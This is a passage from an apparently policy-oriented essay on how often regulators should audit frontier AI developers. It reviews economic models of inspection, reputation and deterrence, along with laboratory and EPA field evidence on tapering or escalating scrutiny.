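1. Having good quality at an inspection, and not bad, is worth 1/(r + s) to the firm, because the advantage in income starts at 1, fades at rate s and loses value at rate r.
2. Effort now improves the firm's quality at rate s, but the firm must wait for the next inspection to benefit, and quality may change again in the meantime. If the next inspection is T years away, the firm counts its benefit at e^(−(r+s)T) of the full amount.
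3. Full effort pays if the expected value of e^(−(r+s)T) is at least q = k(r + s)/s, and this has to hold at every moment.

If the regulator inspects at random at a constant rate of a per year, the expected value in the third step is a/(a + r + s). Setting this equal to q gives the lowest rate that works:

a = (r + s)q / (1 − q)

Suppose r is 0.1, s is 0.5 and k is 0.5. Then q is 0.6 and a is 0.9, so the regulator inspects every 13 months on average. It would have to inspect about every 10 months if the dates were fixed. The firm's incentive under fixed dates is weakest just after an inspection, so the dates have to be close enough together to motivate it even then. This gives the firm more incentive than it needs for the rest of the interval, whereas random inspections give it just enough at every moment. In this illustration, a fixed annual audit would cost more than random ones and would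 still leave the firm idle for a while after each visit.

Varas and colleagues prove that inspecting at a constant random rate is best if the regulator values inspections only for their effect on the firm. But the findings are often useful in themselves, for example because officials can act on a hazard before it causes an accident. An inspection soon after the last one then has little value, because the findings are unlikely to have changed, so the best policy starts with a period without inspections. When that period ends, the regulator inspects either every firm or a fixed share of them, and checks any remaining firms at random at the same constant rate as before.

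With the numbers above and a quiet period of six months, the regulator would inspect about 52 percent of firms at the six-month mark and check the others at a rate of 0.9 a year. Scheduled reviews for everyone are best when inspections cost little relative to the value of what they reveal. The best policy includes random checks when effort is burdensome enough that firms are strongly tempted to cut corners.

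Neither policy makes inspections less frequent as a clean record grows. An inspection reveals a firm's current quality exactly, so the newest result makes all earlier ones irrelevant, and a firm with ten clean audits is in the same position as a firm with one. This follows partly from the model's assumption that firms differ only in their current quality and that none is more honest by nature than another. A long record therefore reveals nothing lasting about a firm. The case for a taper depends on the opposite assumption, that repeated clean audits show what kind of company a developer is.

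The audit rate can still depend on results. The quiet period may be longer after a good result than after a bad one if information about weak performers is more valuable. Varas and colleagues give the example of British schools, where from 2009 inspectors visited outstanding schools every five years and inadequate ones every two. If inspections burden the firm, a regulator can also reward it with fewer of them, as in the two-group schemes.

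The best inspection rate also depends on outside news. If bad quality tends to come to light through accidents or complaints, a firm with a good reputation has more to lose from such news. The news then partly replaces inspections, and the best inspection rate falls as the firm's reputation improves. An earlier draft by Varas and colleagues shows that the best rate instead rises with reputation if good news comes out faster than bad. Incident reports and whistleblowers are therefore important to any reduction in audits of frontier AI developers. A failure of internal oversight might leave no trace outside the company for years, and then no outside news would replace the missing inspections.

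Committing to random audits is also harder than committing to a date. A regulator that oversees thousands of firms can publish the share it inspects each year, and anyone can check the count. With only a handful of large frontier developers, outsiders could not easily tell whether a year without audits was due to chance or a broken promise.

### Auditing where the doubt is greatest

*Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (Ablyatifov and Lukyanov, 2026) assumes instead that character is lasting. In its model, a grant administrator repeatedly decides whether to fund the same agency. The agency is either honest, and always carries out the funded project, or strategic, and will take the money for itself if that pays better. In each period the administrator refuses funding, grants it without checks, or grants it under an audit program that inspects the project with some fixed probability.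 She can commit only for the current period. The agency learns whether the audit program applies before it decides what to do with the money, and an inspection always shows correctly whether it carried out the project.

The administrator mainly audits agencies with middling reputations. She gives no money to agencies below a lower threshold, and she funds those above an upper threshold without auditing them, because they are so likely to be honest that the audit program is no longer worth its cost. The upper threshold is R = 1 − c/B, where c is the cost of the program and B is the value of a completed project.

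Suppose a project costs 1.2 to fund and is worth 2, the audit program costs 0.2 and inspects half of all projects, and the discount factor is 0.9. The administrator then refuses funding when R is below 0.27 and audits when R is between 0.27 and 0.9. An agency that starts at R = 0.6 stays there until its first inspection. If it is strategic, it completes the project one time in six and otherwise takes the money. An inspection that finds theft ends the funding permanently, and a clean one raises R to exactly 0.9.

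When R is 0.9, the administrator inspects at random and skips the program in 22 percent of periods. A strategic agency takes the money whenever she skips and behaves well in the other periods, because the occasional chance to steal gives it a reason to stay in good standing. Every inspection from then on is clean, whether the agency is honest or not, so R stays at 0.9. A strategic agency can therefore keep passing audits indefinitely while it diverts more than a fifth of its grants.

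The audit rate here falls only once with a clean record, from 50 percent of periods to 39 percent after the first clean audit. Only agencies whose reputation was above 0.9 from the start go unaudited, and no number of clean audits can bring another agency into that group. A strategic agency that goes unaudited takes all the money. The expected share of money that goes to its purpose is nearly 100 percent just below the 0.9 threshold, 98 percent at it and 90 percent just above it, so a better reputation can go along with worse conduct.

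Cheaper audits also have mixed effects in this model, but for a different reason than in Achim and Knoepfle's. If the program's cost falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the administrator is willing to audit up to R = 0.95. A clean audit must then be stronger evidence of honesty, so in equilibrium strategic agencies pass less often. Fewer of them keep their funding, and the long-run project completion rate falls from 65 to 62 percent. The administrator is still better off, because she spends less on audits and funds fewer agencies that steal. If the program instead inspects three quarters of projects at the old cost, completion rises slightly, to 66 percent, and a strategic agency at the threshold gets away with stealing 15 percent of its grants instead of 22 percent.

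All this assumes that inspections never accuse an honest agency. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov point out that if false accusations were possible, a strategic agency might not behave at the threshold, even under the audit program. Auditors of AI developers will surely make some false accusations. The more useful lesson for AI is that if a developer can tell which models or years an auditor will examine, its clean audits are evidence about only those models and years.

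| Model | Who can commit | What each side sees | Audit rate as clean audits accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achim and Knoepfle | Nobody | The inspector sees quality only by inspecting | Zero after each clean audit, then constant; no further fall |
| Varas and colleagues | The regulator, to a whole policy | Everyone sees the inspection results | Constant, or a quiet period and then constant; at most the last result matters |
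| Ablyatifov and Lukyanov | The administrator, for one period at a time | The agency knows whether the audit program applies before it acts | Falls once, after the first clean audit |

### When others see only the recent past

A record deters violations only if people look at it. *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (Liu, 2011) studies customers who must pay to learn about a firm's past behavior, and pay more to look further back. The firm is either good or opportunistic, and neither it nor the customers can commit in advance to what they will do. The opportunistic firm behaves well until its last lapse is further back than any customer will look. Then it exploits the customers who trust it most, and the cycle repeats. In Liu's 2006 draft, this cycle appears in every equilibrium for a wide class of such games.

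The customers in Liu's model choose at random how much of the firm's record to buy. Achim and Knoepfle observe that customers do this in the same way every period, so scrutiny does not decline as the record improves. The firm can still exploit its reputation because it knows the limit of that scrutiny.

*Limited Records and Reputation Bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz 2014) models a market in which new customers see only the last few periods of the firm's record, and see them for free. Customers can know that the firm is opportunistic and still trust it more and more. The firm has a reason to treat the present customer decently while it waits for a more trusting one, so a later, less informed customer is the one treated badly. Nobody chooses an audit rate in this model, but it gives a reason not to treat trust as evidence of honesty. Investors and business customers may keep dealing with a developer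 because they expect it to behave well this year, without believing that it is honest.

An audit schedule could create the same kind of window. If a regulator considered only the last three audits, a developer that had failed one would know when the failure would stop counting. It would have a strong reason to comply until then and a weaker one afterwards.

The firm may also be able to shorten its own record. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, compares an honest firm, which always supplies high quality and never deletes anything, with an opportunistic one that can easily erase its records. Customers who see a short record cannot tell whether the firm is new or has erased part of its record. Pei proves that even a small share of opportunists can wipe out nearly all the benefit a long-lived firm would get from building a reputation. Even if the honest firm can commit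 to a disclosure policy, the opportunist earns no more than it would if customers learned nothing.

The earlier argument that a later auditor could find an old violation in an AI developer's logs holds only if the developer cannot delete or rewrite those logs in the years between audits. Less frequent audits give the developer more time to do so, and an auditor who arrives after three years may struggle to notice what is missing.

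### Why reputations fade even when the whole record is visible

A complete and permanent record does not solve the problem if the findings in it are unreliable. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies a long-lived firm that faces a series of short-lived customers. The firm may be a committed type, which always behaves in the same way, or a normal one, which acts in its own interest. After each period everyone sees a noisy signal of the firm's conduct. No auditor chooses when to look, so the rate of monitoring does not depend on the record. The paper proves that customers eventually learn when a firm is normal, so such a firm cannot permanently keep a reputation for conduct that goes against its short-term interest.

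In simplified form, the argument starts by supposing that the normal firm always complied. Its signals would then look just like a committed firm's, so no signal would change anyone's opinion of it, and it would lose nothing by violating. The normal firm must therefore violate at least some of the time. But then its signals differ on average from a committed firm's, and over a long enough period observers can tell that it isn't committed.

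The temptation grows with the record, as a numerical example shows. Suppose an audit clears a committed developer 95 percent of the time and a violating one 70 percent of the time, and a strategic developer always violates. If R, the probability people assign to the developer being committed, starts at 0.5, fifteen clean audits raise it to 0.99. If the next audit reports a violation, R drops only to 0.94, because people attribute the finding to error. The same finding at R = 0.5 would lower it to 0.14. The developer with the best record therefore has the least to fear from one bad audit, and if audits became less frequent as R rose, it would also be audited least often.

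Perfect monitoring would change the result. If every violation came to light and no honest firm was ever accused, a single violation would reveal that a firm is strategic, and Cripps and colleagues show that a reputation can then last forever. The theorem also requires that any signal can follow any action, and that enough signals would eventually distinguish one action from another. Neither condition holds in Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's grant model, where inspections are exact and unaudited periods produce no signal. The strategic agency in that model can therefore steal indefinitely without being found out.

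Audits of frontier AI have the weaknesses of both models, since the findings are noisy and a year without an audit may produce none. The theorem also describes what happens after enough signals without specifying how long that takes. With one audit a year, it could take longer than any current developer will exist.

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a realistic model of lasting reputations needs some source of renewed doubt about the firm, such as the possibility that its type changes. That assumption seems natural for AI companies, since a new chief executive, a merger or a shortage of money could turn a committed developer into a strategic one. Old clean audits would then count for less each year, even if all of them had been accurate. But R would also never settle close to 1, so a bad finding would still damage the developer's reputation, and a developer with a long clean record would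 still have a reason to comply.

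## What a developer learns when no audit comes

Developers also judge auditors by their record. A developer that expects an audit in most years and sees none for three years may have been lucky, or its auditor may be short of staff or money. The developer cannot tell which, but it can estimate the odds, and the estimate affects whether it thinks complying is still in its interest.

Lukyanov (2025), in *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, predicted that inspections would become less frequent as a firm's reputation for honesty grew. By September 2026 the paper had a new title, *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, a new model and a different central result, about periods without audits. Anyone who cites the paper to support making audits less frequent is citing the 2025 version.

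### An auditor that may be unable to audit

In the new model, a firm and an auditor interact repeatedly. The firm either always complies or is strategic, and the auditor is either capable or constrained. A constrained auditor can rarely carry out an audit. A capable one chooses between low and high effort. Even at low effort it audits more often than a constrained auditor, but high effort doesn't guarantee an audit.

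An audit detects an existing violation with probability d < 1 and never produces a false finding against a firm that complied. Finding a violation ends the relationship. Both sides see whether an audit took place and what it found, but neither sees the other's type or effort.

If only the current period mattered, violating would pay whenever the expected audit rate was below

p* = b / (d(b + f))

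The gain b also appears in the denominator because a firm that is caught loses its gain as well as paying the fine.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the auditor is constrained. A constrained auditor audits in 10 percent of periods and a capable one in 60 percent, so the firm at first expects an audit half the time. A constrained auditor stays away in 90 percent of periods and a capable one in only 40 percent, so each silent period makes incapacity more likely. If w is the probability that the auditor is constrained, q is the constrained auditor's audit rate and p is the rate the firm expects overall, one silent period changes w to

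w(1 − q) / (1 − p)

| Silent periods in a row (all figures are illustrations) | Probability that the auditor is constrained | Expected audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 36% | 42% |
| 2 | 56% | 32% |
| 3 | 74% | 23% |
| 4 | 86% | 17% |
| 5 | 94% | 13% |

If violating saves the firm $1 million, the fine is $4 million, and audits find 80 percent of violations, then p* is 25 percent. A firm that considers only the current period would therefore start violating after three periods without an audit, even though the auditor has not changed.

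### Quiet years are not a clean record

When no audit comes, the firm's own reputation, R, does not change. The firm is equally likely to go unaudited whether or not it complied, so the lack of an audit is no evidence about its conduct.

A clean audit is evidence about both the developer and the auditor. Suppose R starts at 50 percent and a strategic firm always violates. One clean audit then raises R to 83 percent and lowers the probability that the auditor is constrained from 20 to 4 percent. After three periods without an audit, R is still 50 percent. A regulator that counted years without a finding instead of clean audits would therefore relax its scrutiny of a developer it had learned nothing about, when that developer had less reason to fear an audit.

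The public can make the same mistake. Lukyanov shows that if outsiders know only that a firm has never been caught, the strategic firms with that record are increasingly those with constrained auditors. With the numbers above, 20 percent of strategic firms start with a constrained auditor, but the share is 58 percent among those that violate for three periods without being caught. A public register of developers should therefore list how many audits each one has had, since "no violations found" could mean five clean audits or none.

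An audit after a long gap restores much of the lost deterrence. If the firm passes an audit after three periods without one, the probability that the auditor is constrained falls from 74 to 32 percent, and the expected audit rate rises from 23 to 44 percent.

### The capacity trap

In Lukyanov's definition, a capacity trap occurs when a strategic firm violates and a capable auditor makes its greatest effort, but the firm still expects an audit rate below p*. The auditor works hard because violations are likely, but the firm cannot see that effort, and only an actual audit would change what it expects.

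The main theorem gives conditions under which enough silence is certain to lead there. A constrained auditor must audit too rarely to deter violations, and a capable one at full effort must audit often enough. An audit that is sure to meet a violation must be worth its cost to the auditor. The firm's reputation must also start low enough for auditing to seem worthwhile. The argument then has three steps:

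1. Each silent period raises the odds that the auditor is constrained by at least a fixed factor, whatever effort a capable auditor has been making.
2. The expected audit rate eventually falls so low that a strategic firm violates no matter how the relationship might continue.
3. Since every strategic firm now violates, a capable auditor makes full effort, but the firm's expected audit rate remains too low.

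This holds in every equilibrium, but only after a run of silence of the required length. The theorem does not show that such a run is likely, since a clean audit or a finding can interrupt it.

The required run can also be very long. In one example, the constrained auditor audits in 2 percent of periods and the capable one in 20 or 80 percent, depending on effort. The firm at first thinks the two types equally likely. A simple version of the theorem needs seven silent periods when the discount factor δ is 0.5, but it fails if the players are patient enough. A second version works for any δ below 1. With nearly the same starting point, it needs 61 silent periods at δ = 0.5, 575 at δ = 0.9 (more than five centuries if one audit is due each year) and 9,892 at δ = 0.99.

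These lengths are certain to be enough, but the trap may begin much sooner. They are so large partly because the proof allows for a capable auditor that made little effort all along, in which case the firm learns little from the silence. In the earlier illustration, a firm with δ = 0.9 is sure to violate once it expects an audit less than about 15 percent of the time. It reaches that point after five silent periods if it believes a capable auditor would have made full effort in each.

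The model also leaves out the profits a firm earns while complying, so the firm loses only the chance to violate again when the relationship ends. A frontier developer forced to close would lose its lawful profits too, which gives it a further reason to comply. In the illustration, even the constrained auditor's 10 percent rate would deter a firm that stood to lose about $8.3 million in future profits, a small sum for a frontier developer. The trap is therefore a danger mainly where a firm that is caught loses little more than the fine. Illinois may be such a place, because a finding there leads to a modest fine and a public report but doesn't stop the company from operating.

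Helping the weakest auditors makes a stretch without audits less damaging, because the firm's expectation of an audit falls more slowly. Suppose the constrained auditor's rate rises from 10 to 30 percent and the capable one's falls from 60 to 55 percent, which keeps the initial average at 50 percent. After three periods without an audit, the firm still expects one 43 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent under the original rates. Lukyanov proves that narrowing the gap in this way always slows the decline, as long as capable auditors make full effort. Whether narrowing the gap costs more depends on the price of each kind of capacity. For AI, a shared reserve of staff might help auditors who run short.

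### Deterrence after a publicized violation

A violation that becomes public has the opposite effect, at least for a time. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) models a regulator that faces a new firm in each period and gains from convicting offenders. Restarting inspections after a pause costs extra because the regulator has to hire specialists and learn about the industry again. Firms see past convictions but not inspections that found nothing.

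A conviction shows that the regulator was inspecting. Firms expect inspections to continue for a while, because a regulator that stopped would have to pay the start-up cost again later, so fewer firms offend. This effect, called residual deterrence, fades as time passes without another conviction. Firms think it increasingly likely that the regulator has stopped inspecting, and offending returns to its usual level. For at least a month after a six-month police crackdown in Georgetown ended, for example, residents still believed that offenders were more likely to get caught.

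The start-up cost makes residual deterrence last longer, but it also raises the usual level of offending. Let c be the cost of inspecting for one period, S the start-up cost and y the value of a conviction to the regulator. The usual probability of an offense is

(c + (1 − δ)S) / (y − δS)

For illustration, if c is 1, y is 10 and δ is 0.9, this probability is 10 percent when the start-up cost S is 0, 15 percent when S is 2 and 27 percent when S is 5. It has to rise with S because otherwise the regulator would not find it worthwhile to resume inspections.

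For a developer with a long clean record, residual deterrence would have to come from findings against other companies. With a handful of large developers and one audit a year each, such findings may be years apart, and auditing less often would make them even rarer.

Dilmé and Garrett also give a reason to be cautious about disclosing inspections. If the regulator discloses every inspection, firms know when it has stopped inspecting. In the same illustration with S at 5, firms offend 60 percent of the time after a period without inspections, because only a high rate of offending makes it worthwhile for the regulator to resume. They prove that full disclosure raises average offending in the long run if the regulator deals with firms frequently enough. When dealings are less frequent, disclosure can raise or lower it.

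Illinois is close to full disclosure, but its law also fixes the audit schedule. In this model, the regulator decides in each period whether to inspect. The result is therefore a better argument against letting officials decide whether to inspect than against publishing a schedule they must follow.

### Whether a reputation for toughness can last

*Inducing Good Behavior via Reputation* (Özdoğan and Barlo, 2021) finds that a regulator can audit diligently for a few years and then rely on its reputation when each firm deals with it only once. In the model, a tough regulator always audits diligently, while a strategic one does so only when that serves its interests. Firms see all past detections.

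A firm complies without any auditing once the probability that the regulator is tough exceeds b/(d(b + f)). This threshold equals p* because, at that point, only a tough regulator would still be auditing. From then on nobody violates, so nobody discovers that the regulator has stopped auditing, and it keeps its reputation forever. In one of the paper's examples, raising the probability from 50 percent to the required 89 percent takes five detections in a row.

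The result changes when the regulator faces the same patient firm every year. Özdoğan and Barlo assume that this firm breaks the rules with at least a small probability in each period. Each time it does so without getting caught, it learns something about the regulator that the regulator cannot observe. A strategic regulator that relied on its reputation would stop auditing, and the firm would eventually find out. They prove that if both sides are patient enough, the firm cannot settle into a pattern of complying with only these occasional lapses.

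Frontier developers are much more like the patient firm, and they can test the auditor by accident. If staff forget a quarterly review that the company's safety framework promises, and nobody outside notices, managers learn how closely the company is being watched.

A developer may learn even more from an audit that misses a lapse than from no audit at all. The public sees a clean audit and thinks better of both the developer and the auditor, while the developer knows that the auditor overlooked something. In Lukyanov's model this private knowledge has no value, because constrained and capable auditors are equally good at finding violations once they arrive. In practice, an auditor without enough staff to visit often probably can't look closely either.

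### Announced and unannounced reductions

If a capable auditor comes to trust a developer more and cuts its audit rate from 60 to 30 percent without announcing it, the chance of three periods in a row without an audit rises from 6 to 34 percent. A developer that doesn't know about the change can't distinguish it from an auditor running out of staff. After three such periods, it will draw the conclusion in the table above and expect an audit only 23 percent of the time. That is below the p* of 25 percent needed for deterrence, although the true rate of 30 percent would have been enough if the developer had known it.

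Announcing the schedule removes this confusion if the auditor keeps to it. When no audit is scheduled for 2031, capable and constrained auditors both stay away that year, so the developer learns nothing from their absence about which kind it faces. It would learn far more if the auditor missed a scheduled audit. Suppose a capable auditor completes 95 percent of scheduled audits and a constrained one completes half. A single missed audit then raises the probability that the auditor is constrained from 20 to 71 percent. A regulator should therefore promise only as many audits as it is confident it can deliver.

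If a gap in audits is announced in advance, the developer can break the rules during it unless a later audit covers that year too. A public draw at the end of each year could instead decide whether auditors examine the year just finished. The developer would not know the result while choosing how to behave, and if no audit came, everyone could tell whether the draw had called for one.

Under the Illinois law the developer has to arrange the audit, so a missing report would be the developer's own violation. If a company skipped its audit and the Attorney General did not sue, other developers would have reason to suspect that the state lacked the people or the will to enforce the law.

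### Auditors who depend on developers

The capacity trap assumes that a capable auditor wants to catch violators. An auditor worried about losing its client may not want to, so even with a full staff it could be no more of a threat to a violator than a constrained auditor.

Brundage and colleagues point out that outside evaluators also need developers' cooperation to get access to future models, and may soften their conclusions to keep it. They mention several other sources of payment for auditors, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry and large business customers. Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. The paper recommends none of these options yet, since evidence on how well they work is limited, but it calls for progress toward an alternative by the end of 2026.

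Making audits less frequent after clean results would increase the pressure on auditors. If an annual audit costs $1 million and a clean result lets a developer skip the next two, the developer saves $2 million over three years and avoids two years of scrutiny. This gives it more reason to look for a lenient auditor. The auditor, however, loses two years of fees if it reports a clean result, so it might exaggerate small deviations to keep the annual work if the developer cannot easily replace it. Funding audits through a levy and having someone other than the developer choose the auditor would weaken both incentives.

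Fewer audits could also make auditors more dependent on each client. In other fields, rules on auditor independence often treat a client as a possible threat to that independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors can stay below such limits, because there are so few frontier developers. For example, an audit firm with five clients each paying $1 million a year gets 20 percent of its revenue from each one. If clean records reduced all five to one audit every three years, the firm's average annual revenue would fall from $5 million to about $1.7 million, and in some years a single client might supply all of that year's revenue.

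That firm would probably have to lay people off. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized safety evaluators employed only a few hundred people full-time in total. METR had between 21 and 50, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff. Losing even one experienced team would be noticeable in a field this small.

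Auditors' skills can also fade while they are still employed. An auditor who last examined a developer's systems three years ago would have to relearn most of them. Dilmé and Garrett describe this kind of start-up cost. Their example is the US Federal Trade Commission, which needed a new forensics laboratory, new experts and equipment when it turned to privacy violations by large companies in the late 2000s. In their model, a higher start-up cost leads to more offending whenever there has been no recent conviction.

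Auditors would keep their general skills if they spent the time saved on other developers. But there are so few large developers that most could earn a clean record at about the same time, leaving auditors little other work. Reducing audits for all of them at once could turn a capable auditor into a constrained one, and a developer would then be right to take the lack of audits as a sign that the auditor was weak.

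## What happened where inspections followed the record

Economists have tested parts of this theory in laboratory experiments with students and in field studies of polluting factories. The field studies mostly measure what happens when a regulator treats firms with bad records more harshly. The most direct evidence on easing inspections after good results comes from the laboratory, where researchers can see every violation, including those no inspector finds.

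### Students in the two inspection groups

*The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator* (Clark, Friesen and Muller, 2004) compared random inspections with two schemes described earlier. Harrington's moves a firm from the light group to the heavy one when it fails an inspection, and Friesen's moves firms there by lottery. No scheme did best on both compliance and the number of inspections. Friesen's lottery needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's scheme did well on compliance per inspection. Under Harrington's rules, participants complied 12 percent of the time in the light group and 75 percent in the heavy one.

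That experiment used only one cost of complying. Cason and Gangadharan varied the cost, using the inspection rates and fines given earlier (a 20 percent rate and a fine of 50 in the light group, 50 percent and 300 in the heavy one). Their 114 students each made 61 choices over seven sequences of periods. After each period there was a 90 percent chance of another, which works like a discount factor of 0.9. Between sequences, the researchers changed how much a violation saved and how likely a clean inspection was to return someone to the light group.

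Harrington's model predicts that everyone in the light group will violate unless a violation saves only 7. In the heavy group, the prediction depends on both numbers.

| Saved by violating | Chance of return after a clean inspection | Violations in heavy group, predicted | Violations in heavy group, observed | Violations in light group, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 0% | 15% | 17% |
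| 100 | 10% | 0% | 22% | 73% |
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 18% | 83% |
| 200 | 10% | 100% | 49% | 86% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 37% | 89% |
| 375 | 10% | 100% | 81% | 90% |
| 375 | 90% | 100% | 64% | 93% |

The rows for a saving of 200 are the best test of leverage, the extra incentive that comes from the chance to return to the light group. Raising that chance from 10 to 90 percent should have cut violations in the heavy group from 100 percent to zero, but they fell only from 49 to 37 percent. The effect was statistically significant but about an eighth of the predicted size. In the last three sequences, when participants had more practice, violations fell somewhat more, from 47 to 29 percent.

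Cason and Gangadharan explain the difference with a model of imperfect choice, in which people usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close. People choose a strategy worth U with a probability proportional to e^(U/μ), where a larger μ means more mistakes. When a violation saves 100 and the chance of return is 10 percent, always complying is worth 3,000 to someone in the heavy group, complying only in the heavy group is worth about 3,125, and never complying is worth 2,500. With the μ that best fits the whole experiment, the predicted rate of never complying is 22 percent, the same as the violation rate in the table. They also tested whether a dislike of risk could explain the results instead, and found no sign that it did.

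When the audit rate is near the deterrence threshold, p*, complying and violating are worth almost the same to a firm. In Harrington's model, a firm that gains even one dollar by complying does so every time, but in the model of imperfect choice it complies only about half the time. If developers make decisions at all like these students, the audit rate has to stay well above p* even after it is reduced for a clean record.

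The experiment also gives some evidence on slow forgiveness. When a violation saved 200 and return was likely, the counts of choices imply that participants complied 30 percent of the time overall and faced inspections in about 31 percent of periods. When return was unlikely, they complied 42 percent of the time, with inspections in about 43 percent of periods. Slow forgiveness raised total compliance because people spent more time in the heavy group, but it required more inspections in about the same proportion. (These are not long-run rates, since the sequences were short and chance decided which group each person started in.)

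Slow forgiveness did better than that in the earlier illustration because audits burdened even firms that passed. The experiment did not test that mechanism, because a clean inspection cost participants nothing. The stakes were also tiny, since a violation that saved 200 was worth about 13 cents at the researchers' exchange rate.

### What participants did with lighter inspection

The same data show that participants violated more often once a good result had reduced their scrutiny, but mainly when a violation saved them a lot. When it saved 100 and return was likely, participants violated 18 percent of the time in the heavily inspected group and 83 percent in the lightly inspected one. When it saved only 7, the rates were 15 and 17 percent.

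The expected fine explains most of this. It was 150 in the heavy group and 10 in the light group, so even in the light group it exceeded a saving of 7, but not a saving of 100. Lighter inspection did little harm when the remaining expected fine was enough by itself to deter a violation, and a great deal of harm otherwise. Friesen's theoretical result about full compliance leads to the same condition.

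People got better at exploiting the light group with practice. When a violation saved 200 and return was likely, the violation rate there was 89 percent over the whole experiment and 96 percent in the last three sequences. A developer would get far fewer rounds of practice, but it would have lawyers and compliance staff to study the schedule.

A real taper would differ from the experiment in two ways that affect the comparison. The light group had a lower fine as well as fewer inspections, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Participants also knew the exact chance of an inspection, so they had no reason to read a period without inspections as a sign that the inspector was short of staff.

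The experiment also could not show whether a clean record indicates an honest character. Every participant violated at least a third of the time and complied at least 15 percent of the time, so none behaved like the committed firm in the reputation models, which complies whatever the incentive. A company might have such a character because of its founders or culture, but an experiment with students playing for a few dollars is a poor way to test for it.

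Another laboratory result supports having auditors examine the years they skipped. Cason and Gangadharan describe a 1993 tax experiment by Alm, Cronshaw and McKee in which a random audit that found cheating could lead to further audits of either earlier or later periods. Compliance was lower when the extra audits covered later periods, because people could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly for the next two periods, so the extra audits did them no harm. They couldn't avoid extra audits of earlier periods this way, because they had already filed those reports.

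### Escalating penalties for air pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state counterparts run something close to Harrington's scheme. They classify a plant found breaking air pollution rules as a violator, and can classify one with serious or repeated violations as a high priority violator. High priority violators face more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs, and can leave that status only by resolving every outstanding violation.

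Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated what this escalation achieves. They used quarterly records from 2007 to 2013 that cover more than 100,000 industrial plants. A 2019 draft by Blundell and colleagues gives the average treatment of plants by status:

| Status | Inspected in a given quarter | Average time between inspections at that rate | New violation recorded in a given quarter | Average fine per quarter |
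|---|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | About 3 years | 0.3% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | About 13 months | 3.2% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | About 8 months | 9.3% | $8,050 |

Inspectors thus visit plants in good standing about once every three years, and 88.5 percent of plants were never recorded as out of compliance during the period. A violation enters these records only if an inspector finds it or the plant reports it, so some of the difference in recorded violations must come from the difference in inspections. The high compliance rate is therefore weaker evidence for tapering inspections than it appears.

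For every 100 inspections, the records show about 4 new violations at plants in compliance, 14 at regular violators and 24 at high priority violators. Self-reports make these ratios less precise, but the ratios still suggest that a bad record helps predict another violation.

#### Why escalation can replace fines

The 2019 draft explains the advantage of escalation with a two-period example. A plant has a violation in the first period and can pay for a repair that may not work. It may also have a new violation in the second period. The regulator wants the plant to attempt the repair but finds it costly to impose fines.

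For an illustration, suppose the repair costs the plant $100,000 and works 80 percent of the time, and the chance of a new violation is 20 percent. The regulator can choose among three rules:

- **The same fine for every violation in each period.** The fine has to be at least $125,000 to make the repair worthwhile. A plant that attempts the repair still pays an average of $175,000, most of it for the first violation, which it had no chance to fix in time.
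- **A fine only for having two violations at once.** This has to be at least $625,000, but a plant that attempts the repair pays it only 4 percent of the time, or $25,000 on average.
- **A fine only for failing to attempt the repair.** A fine just above $100,000 is enough, and a plant that makes the attempt never pays it.

The third rule uses the plant's history and produces the same repair without fines. It works only if the regulator can tell whether the plant made a real attempt. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a heavy penalty for leaving an audit finding uncorrected, with little or no penalty for the first deviation. The rule doesn't cover when to audit a developer with no findings against it.

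#### How the estimates come about

The full model works in three steps:

1. From the records, Blundell and colleagues estimate how likely the agency is to inspect, fine or reclassify a plant in each situation.
2. They infer what plants find costly from when plants choose to invest in pollution control. A plant that invests quickly once it faces higher fines must find fines expensive compared with investment.
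3. They change the fines in the model and calculate how plants with those costs would respond.

The second step gives some support to the idea that inspections are themselves a penalty. For the largest group, about 44 percent of plants, an inspection was as unwelcome as a fine of $37,400. At the inspection rates in the table, moving from compliance to high priority status would cost such a plant about $11,600 a quarter in extra inspections, more than the average fine of $8,050. But the next largest group, 17 percent of plants, seemed to benefit from inspections, and in a simpler model that treats all plants alike, the cost of an inspection was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

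Blundell and colleagues modeled enforcement without escalation by giving regular and high priority violators the same fine and removing any other burden of high priority status. When they kept total fines at their original level, pollution damages rose by 164 percent, from $1.53 million to $4.04 million per plant per quarter. When they instead kept damages at their original level, average fines rose by 519 percent, from $320 to $1,980 per plant per quarter.

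The first result comes partly from a feedback loop. Without escalation, plants have less reason to fix old violations, so more of them stay in violation. In the model, the share of plants with high priority status rises from 1.4 to 31 percent. Because the same total of fines is spread over many more violators, the average fine per violator falls from about $6,500 to $960 a quarter, which further weakens the incentive to fix violations. In the second result, preventing this requires raising the average fine per violator to about $36,000.

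Both results come from simulations and are fairly imprecise. The estimate of $4.04 million has a standard error of $1.19 million, and in the 2019 draft the two increases were 267 percent and more than 600 percent. The model includes only large investments, so it misses small improvements in how a plant operates. It also assumes that plants correctly understand how the agency will treat them.

The main limitation of the simulations as evidence about a taper is that they keep the inspection rate for each status fixed. Little else changes for plants in compliance, which pay almost no fines under the existing system and none in the simulations without escalation. Inspections do rise in the first simulation, from 9.4 to 20.5 percent of quarters, but only because more plants end up with bad records. The study therefore measures the value of treating bad records more harshly, and it can't be used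 to determine whether the EPA could visit compliant plants every five years instead of every three.

Doubling the fines for high priority violators would cut damages by only 3.3 percent, but those fines are already about 13 times higher than the fines for regular violators. By contrast, the maximum fine in Illinois's AI law only triples after a first violation, and the audit schedule does not change.

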